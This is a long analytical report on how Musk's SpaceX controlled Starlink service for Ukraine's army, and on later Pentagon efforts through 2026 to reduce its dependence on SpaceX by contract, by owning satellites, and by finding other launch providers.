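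The evidence about Beryslav is weaker than the evidence for the order. It comes from two people on the side that failed to complete the encirclement, and encirclements fail for many reasons. The evidence for the order comes from three people who knew of it from the company's side, and several soldiers and officials independently described its effects.

### The Crimea refusal

People often confuse the Kherson shutdown with a separate episode in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. The Crimean episode also took place in September 2022, but it became public a year later, in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Isaacson first wrote that Musk secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection and washed ashore.

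Isaacson corrected that account within days, as Darcy recounts in *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*. Musk wrote that Starlink had not been active in the area and that he had turned down an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted this, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, but it did not. He had wrongly believed that Musk made the policy on the night of the attack. Musk now told him that he had only reaffirmed an existing policy that night.

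The correction relies heavily on Musk's word, and the corrected versions do not quite agree. *The Washington Post*, which had published an extract from the book, added a notice that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack. The notice implies that coverage had existed there, but the rewritten passage, which Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access* prints beside the original, says he had decided not to enable it. If SpaceX had once served the area and then quietly withdrawn, Crimea would look more like Kherson.

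Musk first said he refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". At a conference a few days later he gave more reasons, which Snopes (2023) summarised. He said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from switching on service in Crimea without government approval, and that Ukraine had called in the middle of the night with no advance notice. He also said that the Ukrainian government had no authority over American companies, and that he would have obeyed a directive from President Joe Biden, but none came.

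The sanctions argument is stronger than it may sound. *Prohibited exportation, reexportation, sale, or supply of goods, services, or technology*, a section of the US sanctions regulations, bars Americans from supplying almost anything to Crimea without authorisation. Telecommunications have a general exception, but under *31 C.F.R. § 589.516* it does not cover selling or providing satellite capacity or equipment. Another exception, for personal messaging and web browsing, applies only to services that are free to the public, and it would be hard to apply to an attack on a naval base. Snopes asked the Treasury whether the sanctions prohibited Starlink in Crimea and had received no reply when it published.

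It is less clear that sanctions were Musk's reason at the time. Isaacson, who said he was in touch with Musk during the events, wrote that Musk feared a disaster for the world. If the law had been the main obstacle, Musk could have asked Washington for permission and left the decision to officials. The sanctions also don't help explain the shutdown at Kherson, because they apply only to Crimea.

### Does it matter whether SpaceX cut the service or refused to extend it?

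Refusing to extend a service is usually easier to justify than cutting it off. A phone company does no great wrong by never covering a valley. But if it covered the valley and then shut off service during a flood, people who had counted on it would be worse off than if it had never come, because they might otherwise have bought radios. Cutting off a service is also more likely to break a contract than refusing to extend it.

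This reasoning assumes that users know where the coverage ends, but in Crimea they did not. Ukraine had built its drones and planned its attack around Starlink, and learned that there was no coverage there only after the operation had begun. For the people steering the drones, the effect was much the same as a shutdown. (It is now uncertain whether the drones washed ashore, because the *Post*'s rewritten passage leaves that out.) If SpaceX had told Ukraine where the boundary lay, Ukrainian commanders could have picked another target or another way of steering the drones.

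The distinction between refusing to extend coverage and shutting it off still matters for trust, because only a shutdown makes users doubt every terminal they already have. After Kherson, Ukrainian commanders had to consider that a working connection might be gone within hours. A map of the coverage boundaries would have prevented the misunderstanding over Crimea, but it would have done little for the troops near Kherson, who needed a promise that SpaceX would not move the boundary while they were fighting.

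The distinction between cutting the service and declining to provide it does little to show who held the power. The media critic Dan Kennedy argues in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book* that Musk was running his own foreign policy either way, and that seems right. Kennedy also writes that Musk acted against US interests, which is harder to show because some senior US officials shared Musk's fear of escalation and, by Musk's account, the president never asked him to turn the service on.

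### The bill for the service

SpaceX was also trying to get the Pentagon to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. On 8 September 2022, about three weeks before the Kherson shutdown, SpaceX's senior director of government sales wrote that the company could not fund the terminals there indefinitely. SpaceX asked for $124 million for the rest of the year, to cover the existing service and the terminals that Zaluzhniy wanted. A senior defence official put the cost of a full year at almost $380 million.

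Those sums are based on SpaceX's prices. The company charged $4,500 a month for its most advanced service and said it had offered that level to every terminal in Ukraine, although most users had signed up for a $500 plan. An ordinary customer in Ukraine paid $60. Fortune (2022) reported that the request came to a little over $30 million a month, while Musk put the company's losses at nearly $20 million. The extra terminals would account for some of the difference.

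SpaceX had real costs, including defending the network against Russian jamming and cyberattacks, and a company is entitled to stop giving its product away. The Pentagon's irritation was also understandable. One senior defence official told CNN that SpaceX had "the gall to look like heroes" when others had paid for so much.

Pentagon officials understood SpaceX to be threatening to cut off access to Starlink unless they paid. Nothing could replace Starlink, so in October Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, called Musk to negotiate, a job the department's buyers would normally have handled. Farrow reports that Kahl thanked Musk for his efforts and pleaded for a few weeks to work out a contract. Musk said he could see the entire war unfolding on his laptop, through a map of Starlink activity. He also said he had spoken to Vladimir Putin, which dismayed the officials, though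 he later denied having discussed Ukraine with Putin. After 15 minutes Musk agreed to give the Pentagon more time.

In mid-October Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX could not fund the system indefinitely, but the next day he wrote that it would keep paying for the Ukrainian government's service. According to SpaceNews, Shotwell later said that the request for money had been her idea and "not an Elon thing", and that SpaceX had stopped discussing payment for the existing service with the Pentagon.

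She may well be right that it began as a matter of finance, but the Pentagon had no good way of knowing. Within a month of the letter, the front had lost its connection and Musk had proposed a peace plan on Twitter that would leave Crimea to Russia. SpaceX might have wanted money, wanted to get out of the war, or just asked for payment at a bad time. The Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023.

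### Shotwell's limits on drones

On 8 February 2023, Shotwell told a conference in Washington that Starlink was never meant to be a weapon and that Ukraine had used it in ways no agreement covered. She then told reporters that SpaceX could limit its use with drones and had already done so (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She said the company accepted military use for communications but not for offensive purposes. She would not describe the measures, and when asked whether they had caused the previous autumn's outages, she said she was not sure she knew the answer. She admitted that she had not thought about offensive use when SpaceX began sending terminals.

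Her distinction is hard to apply on a battlefield. A terminal in a trench may carry an officer's call and, a minute later, the drone video an artillery crew uses to aim. Geofences and speed caps can't separate video sent to a medic from video sent to a gunner. A speed cap won't stop the terminal in the trench, and it may well cut off one in a moving ambulance.

SpaceX's other work suggests that it had no general objection to military targeting. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) noted that the US Army was using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster. Shotwell's complaint makes more sense as one about Ukraine's particular agreement and the risks to SpaceX of a live war with Russia.

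It is unclear how much the limits achieved. Fedorov said that same month that every Starlink terminal in Ukraine was working properly, though he had reason to avoid criticizing a supplier he could not replace. By 2025 Ukraine was fitting Starlink antennas to some of its sea drones and bomber drones, so either the limits had gaps or SpaceX had relaxed them.

### Who should judge the risk of escalation

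Musk's fear of nuclear war in September 2022 was reasonable. On 21 September Putin ordered a partial mobilisation and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's "territorial integrity" was at risk. On 30 September he proclaimed the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, which in Moscow's view meant that Ukraine's army was now attacking Russia itself. During these weeks Musk was talking privately to senior officials in the Biden administration. A former White House staffer told Reuters that US intelligence and security officials had told him they were worried that Putin might carry out his threats.

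SpaceX also had its own safety to consider. Russia told the United Nations that month that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target for retaliation. A firm that has supplied hospitals and banks has some right to object when an army's use of the same product exposes the firm to attack.

As far as the known agreements show, SpaceX had no legal obligation to Ukraine's army. AP's *Elon Musk’s refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea* noted that Musk had no military contract when he refused the Crimea request. AP also wrote that he was providing the terminals free, although USAID, Poland and others had paid for thousands of them. Those buyers had not obtained any right to use Starlink in combat. A senior defence official conceded to Farrow that the Pentagon could not have held Musk in breach of contract. The governments were partly to blame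 for this, because they had let an army depend on the service for its operations without settling the terms.

Musk's critics in the US Senate mostly asked why it was up to him to judge the danger, rather than whether he had judged it correctly. Dennis and Tiron (2023) report in *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny* that Jack Reed, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said no private citizen could have the last word on US national security. Jeanne Shaheen, another member of the committee, said she had asked in classified briefings about control over Starlink's use in Ukraine and had not got answers.

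There are good reasons to leave such decisions to officials, who have access to intelligence and answer to a president whom voters can remove. A government may also be able to get something from Moscow in return for holding back an attack on a fleet, whereas a company that holds one back gives up that leverage.

Officials also have to deal with Musk's conflicts of interest. His car company, Tesla, made half its cars in Shanghai, and he told the *Financial Times* that Beijing disapproved of his providing Starlink to Ukraine. Nothing shows that this influenced him. A US official with similar holdings would normally have had to sell them or stay out of decisions that affected them.

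Withholding service also did harm. Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* (2023) pointed out that Russian ships at Sevastopol had launched cruise missiles of the kind Russia was using against civilian targets. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelenskyy, blamed the lack of Starlink service for the deaths of civilians, including children. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon when Ukraine took the city of Kherson in November 2022. This is only slight evidence against Musk's fear, because an event with a one-in-twenty chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

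Musk was not imagining the danger, since US officials shared his fear. But this also weakens his case, because people with the authority to weigh the danger were already talking to him, and no one has shown that they asked for the shutdown. If they did, SpaceX was carrying out government policy. Reuters could not determine whether the White House or the Pentagon discussed the outage with him afterwards. The question of who made the decision came up again in October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk himself had ordered the new restrictions on Starshield, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026).

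Musk narrowed the disagreement by saying he would have followed a presidential directive, since he was conceding that the president should have the final say. But he said this a year after the event, and it bound neither him nor SpaceX. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, said in September 2023 that without assurances that commercial systems would be available, the military could treat them as a convenience in peacetime but could not rely on them in a war.

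## 2023 to early 2026: the Pentagon's attempt to buy control by contract

Kendall wanted a contract that covered combat, which the Pentagon hoped would prevent a repeat of 2022. *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023) reports that such wording had received little attention until Musk's refusal over Crimea. Andrew Hunter, who ran purchasing for the Air Force and Space Force, said the two services expected to use their purchases in combat when necessary. The Space Force had just signed its first Starshield contract, and its chief, General Chance Saltzman, dismissed the Ukraine affair as "old news", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards Contract to SpaceX for Starshield, Its New Satellite Network*.

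A contract gives a customer an agreed price and a legal claim if the supplier withdraws, and in 2022 Ukraine's army had neither. Whether it also gives the customer control depends on who owns the satellites, runs the network and can change its settings. The Pentagon's purchases differed considerably on these points.

### Service for Ukraine

The Pentagon confirmed on 1 June 2023 that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine, but it withheld the cost and dates for security reasons (Albon, 2023). The cost became public ten months later, after a trade newsletter filed a freedom-of-information request. The contract was worth $23 million and ran from June 2023 to May 2024 (Bloomberg, 2024).

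The $23 million was about a sixteenth of the $380 million a year that a defence official had earlier estimated for the whole country, so the contract can have covered only a small part of Ukraine's service. *The New York Times* reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was buying 400 to 500 terminals and would decide where in Ukraine they worked. That number roughly fits the contract's value, since $23 million would pay for about 425 terminals for a year at the $4,500 per terminal SpaceX charged each month for its most advanced service.

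In December 2024, a second contract gave 2,500 Starlink terminals already in Ukraine access to Starshield, raising the total with access from 500 to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). Ukraine had received about 20,000 terminals by October 2022 and many more since, so fewer than one in six had the military service. The rest stayed on commercial plans, many of which Poland and other donors paid for.

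SpaceX owned the satellites and ran the network for all of these terminals. The Pentagon had apparently bought the right to set the geofence for the Starshield terminals, but SpaceX's network still had to apply it. Since SpaceX could upgrade terminals already in the field, at least part of the difference between the two services must come from SpaceX's software and what its network permits.

The customer was also the Pentagon, not Ukraine. If the contracts worked as intended, US officials would decide where those 3,000 terminals operated instead of Musk. This was an improvement for Ukraine only as long as the two governments wanted the same things.

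### Starshield for American forces

The Space Force's first Starshield contract was worth up to $70 million and ran from September 2023 to September 2024, with an option for another year. It bought a subscription for users on land, at sea and on the move, anywhere in the world. A Space Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service used the Starlink satellites, under special Defense Department terms that set it apart from the commercial version. The official did not describe the terms, so it is unclear whether they stopped SpaceX from setting a geofence or a speed cap on its own.

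That same month Musk wrote that Starlink "needs to be a civilian network", while the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it, according to Science Times' *Elon Musk Says Starlink Will Be ‘Civilian Network,’ Starshield for Government Entities* (2023). He was wrong about ownership under the contract the Space Force had just signed, which was for a subscription to a network that SpaceX owned.

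The Pentagon bought this service through a larger arrangement for satellites in low orbit. In July 2023 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, made 16 companies eligible to sell "fully managed" satellite services (DISA, 2023). By September, 20 companies were eligible. Military units and other agencies could order from any of them, up to a combined $900 million over five years, with an option for five more. The last company to join was guaranteed only $2,000 in business, according to DISA's *Proliferated Low Earth Orbit (PLEO) Satellite-Based Services (SBS)*.

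Demand far exceeded the plan. Customers had ordered about $660 million of services by autumn 2024, mostly Starshield, and an official told Via Satellite (2024) that orders would have reached the contract's ceiling in 2025. The Pentagon raised the ceiling to $13 billion in September 2024. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon was also making room for Amazon's Project Kuiper, a competing network that had not yet begun service.

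The 20 eligible companies did not all sell the same thing, so the arrangement was less competitive than it looked. Capella and BlackSky sell pictures of the Earth, and several others resell capacity on other companies' satellites. A unit that wanted fast internet from low orbit had few choices, and Starshield was the easiest to use. Kevin Seybert, who sold Starlink and Starshield to the government, said an early draft of the contract would have required in-person training to install terminals. SpaceX objected that a soldier only had to plug one in and point it at the sky, and the agency made installation services optional.

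This convenience helps explain why the service spread so fast. In August 2024, an Army official joked that he couldn't take ten steps at an exercise without tripping over a Starshield terminal, according to TWZ. The military also put the network on an aircraft carrier and on the new presidential helicopters. Each unit had a good reason to sign up, and none had to consider what would happen if all the others did too.

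Britain followed around the start of 2026, when it began moving operational military traffic from Starlink to the more expensive Starshield, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Starlink's terms of service forbid military end users, which gives armies a reason to switch. But if Musk is right that the US government controls Starshield, an ally that switches gives Washington some control over its military communications.

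### Spy satellites

The Pentagon got much more control over the spy satellites that SpaceX built for the National Reconnaissance Office. Five sources told Reuters that SpaceX signed a classified $1.8 billion contract for hundreds of them in 2021 (*Elon Musk’s SpaceX building spy satellite network for US intel agency*, The Times of Israel). The first launched in 2024. In April 2026, the agency said it had launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them part of this network (NRO, 2026).

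The government owns these satellites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* describes them as the largest fleet the government operates. If NRO staff send the commands, SpaceX cannot switch off the satellites as it can a subscription.

The agency still needs SpaceX over the longer run. Small satellites in low orbit wear out within years and need replacing, and SpaceX both builds the satellites and launches them on its own rockets. It makes nearly everything in-house except the surveillance sensors, which come from Northrop Grumman. If SpaceX refused to continue, the agency would have perhaps a few years to find another builder.

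### A wartime reserve without communications

The Space Force also tried to arrange access to commercial satellites before any war began. It modelled its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies and get peacetime Pentagon business in return. Satellite companies would agree in advance what they would provide in a crisis and at what price, so officials would not have to plead for service over the phone, as Kahl had in 2022.

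The Space Force awarded its first pilot contracts in early 2025, to four companies that track objects in orbit, for about $1.2 million in total. By November 2026 it still had contracts only with space-monitoring companies, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). The reserve therefore did not cover communications, the service that had caused the trouble in Ukraine.

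Communications are probably the hardest service to put into such a reserve. The airline scheme works because many airlines compete for the Pentagon's passengers and cargo, and one that refuses to join loses business to the others. SpaceX was already getting most of the low-orbit orders without promising anything extra. It also has millions of subscribers, whose service could suffer if the military claimed much of the network's capacity in a war.

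### Starlink in the minerals talks

In early 2025, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its critical minerals. In February, Reuters cited three sources as saying that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not agree. One source said the subject came up again when Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv.

Musk called the report false. He wrote in March that SpaceX would never use Starlink as a bargaining chip, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off. The report could still be true, because Musk could speak for SpaceX but not for every US negotiator, and a negotiator can mention that a service might end without making what Rubio would call a threat. But the sources were anonymous, and Ukraine kept its service before and after it signed a minerals agreement at the end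 of April.

Even the possibility of a cutoff exposed a gap in the Pentagon's remedy. A contract between SpaceX and the Pentagon may stop SpaceX from cutting off Ukraine, but the Pentagon can still end the service it funds by not paying. Others paid for most Ukrainian terminals' subscriptions, so the Pentagon would have needed SpaceX's cooperation to cut those off. Musk was then working in the White House, and Ukrainian officials could not assume that he would refuse.

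Poland had reason to worry too. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in March that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk replied, rudely but more or less correctly, that there was no substitute.

### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front and that crews had to fly some missions without video. Michael Nicolls, the engineer who, according to Reuters, had received Musk's order to cut coverage around Kherson, blamed a failure in the internal software that ran the core of the network.

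Military buyers like large constellations because an enemy would have to destroy many satellites to disable the network, rather than a few big ones in high orbit. But having many satellites does not protect against a fault in the software they all share. The Starshield communications service also relies on Starlink's constellation, so special contract terms do not give its users a separate network to fall back on.

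### Cutting off Russia's smuggled terminals

Russia's army also came to rely on Starlink, although SpaceX did not sell to it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in February 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals in occupied territory. Middlemen had bought the terminals in other countries and smuggled them in.

A geofence could not solve this problem near the front, because the front kept moving and Russian and Ukrainian soldiers were often close enough together for the same patch of coverage to serve both. SpaceX would connect Russian units if it drew the boundary too far forward and cut off Ukrainian units if it drew it too far back, as it had near Kherson.

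By January 2026 Russia was fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones so operators could steer them by video deep inside Ukraine. Fedorov, the new defence minister, asked SpaceX to help. The company first imposed a speed cap over Ukraine, which affected Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. In February it moved to a whitelist. Ukrainians registered their terminals with the government, and SpaceX cut off every other terminal in the country. The change badly disrupted Russian military communications.

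This was the best example of shared control in these years. Ukraine decided which terminals were legitimate and SpaceX enforced the decision, and neither could have done it alone. It is weaker evidence that Ukraine could compel SpaceX to act, because the company already had no wish to serve Russia's army, and US sanctions would have made doing so legally dangerous. Even so, a working solution came two years after the first public complaint.

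### Civilian agencies and their resellers

Federal agencies outside the military gave much less thought to control when they adopted Starlink. FedScoop's *As Trump and Elon feud, government demand for Starlink grows* reported that the National Science Foundation was using it in Antarctica, the State Department had bought it for work in countries including Haiti and South Sudan, and Customs and Border Protection relied on it for video and location data at remote sites. A contractor for the Bureau of Land Management used it to keep wildfire crews connected. The Federal Aviation Administration was testing it for weather reports in Alaska, at sites that were not critical to safety.

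Most agencies bought the service through resellers, which handle the procurement paperwork and provide technical support. This solved a problem for government customers, who struggled to reach anyone at SpaceX. In 2023 sea ice cut an undersea cable off Alaska, and the company offered terminals that reconnected about 50 state offices. State officials then asked for an agreement covering the whole state government. Alaska's technology chief, Bill Smith, said that after about a month of talks, SpaceX told them it did not want to do business with state governments and that they should buy the terminals online.

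Maryland bought Starlink terminals, mostly for state parks, on ordinary customer terms, with plans that included 50 gigabytes of data a month. Eric Bathras, a senior state technology official, said the terminals used about two gigabytes a day just searching for the best connection, enough to exhaust the plan before the month ended. In April 2025 SpaceX changed its plans so that, when the network was busy, it could slow down customers who had passed their limit. Maryland's sites slowed down, and Bathras spent weeks trying to find someone at the company to ask about it.

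Few of these uses were critical. A park office can manage with a slow connection, and some fire stations also keep a wired line. But at remote sites and in disaster areas, Starlink may be the only connection that works. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, warned that officials were using the service for essential work without knowing what it could do.

### Giving up a second source for military data

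The Space Force already had the beginnings of an alternative to SpaceX. Its Space Development Agency was buying hundreds of small satellites in batches, some to track missiles and others, the "transport layer", to relay data to troops. It chose several manufacturers by competition, had them build to open standards, and ran the satellites from government control centres. *Space Force rethinking plans for proliferated satellite communications* (Albon, 2025) reported that in June 2025 the Space Force proposed to stop buying relay satellites after the second batch while it considered a little-known network called MILNET. SpaceX was supplying MILNET's satellites and terminals and helping to operate the network.

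There was a reasonable case for the change. According to an Ars Technica article that Station HYPO (2025) reposted, the agency had committed more than $5.6 billion for about 340 relay satellites, or roughly $16 million each, at least ten times the cost of a Starlink satellite. Its suppliers were running late, and one had pulled out because it could not make money. The cost comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's advantage, since a military Starshield satellite presumably costs more than a Starlink one and the Pentagon had not disclosed MILNET's price.

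Senators from both parties objected. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said the Space Force was replacing "robust competition and open standards" with a network it would buy from SpaceX alone. John Hoeven, a Republican whose state hosts one of the agency's control centres, asked Saltzman whether he agreed that the military could not depend on private enterprise to fight a war. Saltzman replied, "Absolutely, we can't be dependent on it." An Air Force spokesperson said the department was looking for a way to include several suppliers, but SpaceX was the only company with a comparable network in orbit.

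Control was part of the disagreement from the start. SpaceX built a few early satellites for the Space Development Agency but did not compete for later contracts. Sources told Ars Technica that this was partly because the agency insisted on operating the satellites itself. MILNET suited the company better. The government would own the network's 480 or more satellites and SpaceX would operate them, with a Space Force mission director passing instructions to the company's staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force is contracting with SpaceX for new, secretive MILNET SATCOM network*.

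A mission director has more control than a subscriber, because the director is an officer who is in charge from day to day and can see what the operators are doing. But a director who cannot operate the satellites without SpaceX's staff still depends on them to carry out orders. The Space Force seems to have seen this problem. When it awarded SpaceX the contract for the renamed network in May 2026, a spokesperson said the government would own and operate it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for ‘Backbone’ of New Data Network*.

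## 2026: higher prices, a retiring rocket and failing competitors

The Pentagon had bought Starshield largely so that nobody could cut off its satellite connections during a war. After the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, SpaceX kept the connections running but asked for more money. Jeans (2026) reported on the dispute for Reuters in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, using Pentagon documents and interviews with five people familiar with it.

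### The price of connecting a drone

The dispute was about LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. It can circle over a target area before it dives and explodes. Many of the LUCAS drones used against Iran carried a satellite terminal for guidance. The Pentagon was paying about $5,000 for each terminal's connection, but SpaceX executives told officials that the drones were effectively using a higher tier of service, worth about $25,000 a month.

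SpaceX argued that the drones' flying conditions matched its aviation plan more closely than its cheaper land and mobile plans. It already distinguished private pilots from ordinary travellers in much the same way. Pentagon officials replied that SpaceX had designed the aviation price for aircraft, while a LUCAS drone uses its connection for minutes or hours and then destroys the terminal. A six-hour flight uses less than one percent of a monthly subscription.

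Jeans puts the price of the drone itself at about $30,000. If each drone needs one month's subscription, the sums look like this:

| | At the old fee | At the new fee |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| One month's connection | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Connection's share of the total | 14 percent | 45 percent |

Reuters reported that the increase almost doubled the cost of each drone. That is roughly right if you compare the new total with the price of the drone alone, but if you include the old fee, the cost rose by 57 percent. An opinion article in EurAsian Times puts the drone at nearly $35,000 and the new total at $60,000, which would make the connection 42 percent of that total. The two prices for the drone differ by the amount of the old fee, so the higher one may already include a connection.

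The same article argues that the fee defeats the purpose of a weapon meant to be cheap enough to launch in large numbers, which seems exaggerated. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, so the extra $20 million for a thousand drones would buy ten Tomahawks. The Pentagon could afford the increase, but it had no other supplier to turn to.

The Pentagon agreed to pay because it was stepping up its strikes at the time. Some officials, including Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, remained uneasy. During a ceasefire in April they raised the subject again with Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the retired general who runs SpaceX's defence business. By late May the Pentagon was considering more than 3,500 further Starshield subscriptions, only 100 of them at the aviation tier. These would cost about $234 million a year at the two disputed prices. Reuters could not establish whether the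 two sides had reached a deal, or at what price.

### What Musk and the Pentagon denied

Musk called the Reuters story false, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that its claims were "simply not based in reality". Neither said what the Pentagon had paid. Musk said the drones had improperly used the civilian Starlink system instead of Starshield.

Musk's account and Reuters' could both be partly true. If the drones had been on a civilian plan, moving them to the proper military one would have raised the bill. But a Pentagon official told Reuters that the department had not violated its agreement with SpaceX, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's account. Reuters had documents as well as sources, so its report of the price increase is probably right, even if the two sides disagree about the reason.

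The timing also put pressure on the Pentagon. On 1 March, the day after the bombing began, Musk responded to a picture of a LUCAS drone that seemed to have a Starlink terminal. He wrote that using commercial terminals on weapons broke the terms of service and that such use "is shut down when discovered". He may only have been restating company policy, but SpaceX executives raised the price within days, and officials who knew of his post had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused the increase. Musk added that the US government operated Starshield and that SpaceX did not control it, but SpaceX still set the price.

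### A phone service for Iran and an outage at sea

The Pentagon and SpaceX were also arguing about the price of a service for Iranian civilians. After Iran crushed protests in January, the Trump administration smuggled in more than 6,000 Starlink terminals so that people could get around Iran's internet blackouts. Once the war intensified, Iranian authorities confiscated terminals and jammed connections in big cities. The Pentagon then asked SpaceX about a service that would connect ordinary mobile phones directly to satellites.

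SpaceX proposed charging up to $500 million to launch the service and $100 million a month to run it, or as much as $1.7 billion for the first year. The price alarmed defence officials. SpaceX had a better case for a high price here than with the drones, because it would be setting up a new service in a country that was trying to block it. But without a competing offer, officials had no easy way to tell how much of the price was profit.

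The Pentagon told Reuters that its satellite purchasing office was trying to find competitors to SpaceX. In May 2026 Starlink had about 10,300 satellites in orbit. Eutelsat's OneWeb had 654, and Amazon Leo, the new name for Project Kuiper, had around 300. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Reuters that SpaceX "certainly has the U.S. government over the barrel", partly because the company has so many other customers.

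A second network would also help when Starlink breaks down. In the summer of 2025, a global Starlink outage cut the connection to unmanned boats that the US Navy was testing and left them bobbing in the ocean. The boats were not in combat, so the Navy lost only some testing time. By the start of the Iran war, the military was using Starshield terminals on more than a dozen kinds of drone, and a similar outage could have disrupted many of them at once.

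### SpaceX stops taking orders for Falcon 9

*A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) reported in October that SpaceX no longer takes bookings for Falcon 9 flights after 2028. The company will still fly missions already booked, including some in the 2030s, and expects the last flight early in that decade. It wants to replace Falcon 9 with Starship, which it is designing to be fully reusable, whereas Falcon 9 loses its upper stage on every flight. The two rockets also compete for room at the Florida launch sites, where SpaceX hopes to launch Starship hundreds of times.

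Starship cannot yet do most of Falcon 9's work for the military. SpaceX designed Starship's satellite release system for its own Starlink satellites, so the rocket can only carry others that are similarly wide and flat. Starship has shown that it can reach low Earth orbit, but it has not shown that it can reach the higher orbits many satellites need. By late October it had flown 14 times and put payloads into orbit once. SpaceX is expected to offer a version for other customers' satellites, but it has not said when, or what size and shape those satellites will have to be.

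The end of 2028 is close for anyone designing a satellite now. Engineers need to know which rocket will carry a satellite, because the rocket determines how large the satellite can be and how much vibration it must survive, so customers often book years ahead. The Italian launch company Avio has already reported a rush of enquiries from customers SpaceX turned away.

Falcon 9 may also become less useful to the government before it retires. Its last Starlink flight could come as early as the end of 2026. Starlink's frequent flights have kept costs low and scheduling flexible, and the remaining customers will then lose much of that benefit.

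SpaceX has good commercial reasons for the change. It plans to start putting AI data centres into orbit as early as 2028, and could eventually have up to a million of these satellites. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its listing, they will make economic sense at scale only if Starship is fully reusable. The company also warned investors that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts", as quoted in Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*.

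SpaceX is much more likely to retire Falcon 9 than Musk was to carry out his short-lived threat to scrap Dragon, because the retirement is a considered business plan and not a hostile act. SpaceX can stop selling the rocket when it no longer wants to build it, even if contracts oblige it to fly the missions it has already sold.

NASA faces the same problem in transporting astronauts. It expects Dragon to wind down by the end of the decade, according to Dominik, and plans to use Boeing's Starliner, launched on ULA's Vulcan, to carry crews in the space station's last years. Starliner has yet to complete a crewed test flight without serious trouble, and Vulcan also has problems.

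### Vulcan and New Glenn

The 2025 awards were supposed to give the Pentagon three companies to launch its most important satellites, but by the summer of 2026 two of them were in trouble.

On 12 February one of the four solid-fuel boosters on a Vulcan malfunctioned shortly after liftoff. The rocket still delivered its satellites, but this was the second booster failure in less than a year and a half. The Space Force stopped using Vulcan for national security missions while it looked for the cause. SatNews (2026) reported that officials expected the investigation to take "many months".

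The Space Force then moved a GPS satellite from Vulcan to Falcon 9, the fourth time it had done this with a GPS launch. It could do so because it had standardised these satellites to fit either company's rocket, a modest safeguard that worked as intended. ULA received a different mission in exchange, which kept the balance of work between the two companies the same. By October, the Space Force had reassigned six national security launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

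Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded during an engine test on 28 May, badly damaging the company's only Florida launch pad. Repairs will probably keep the rocket out of service until 2027. The timing was bad for Blue Origin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards ULA, SpaceX $1 Billion for Seven Launches*, the Space Force had not yet certified New Glenn for military launches in autumn 2025, and the company's next chance to receive orders under the 2025 awards was to come in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

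Neither failure is permanent. ULA was preparing two Vulcans for launch in late October, and Dominik thinks the rocket could take over some of SpaceX's military missions if those flights go well. But the Pentagon still has a problem, because its second and third suppliers are recovering from accidents while its first is winding down the rocket the Pentagon relies on.

### Three missions without a rocket

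In autumn 2026 the Space Force tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to fly them. Politico reported this on 22 October, citing two people familiar with the missions (Boggioni, 2026, *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*). A former Space Force official told Politico that "everybody's having problems" and that the service was "freaking out a little bit about launch".

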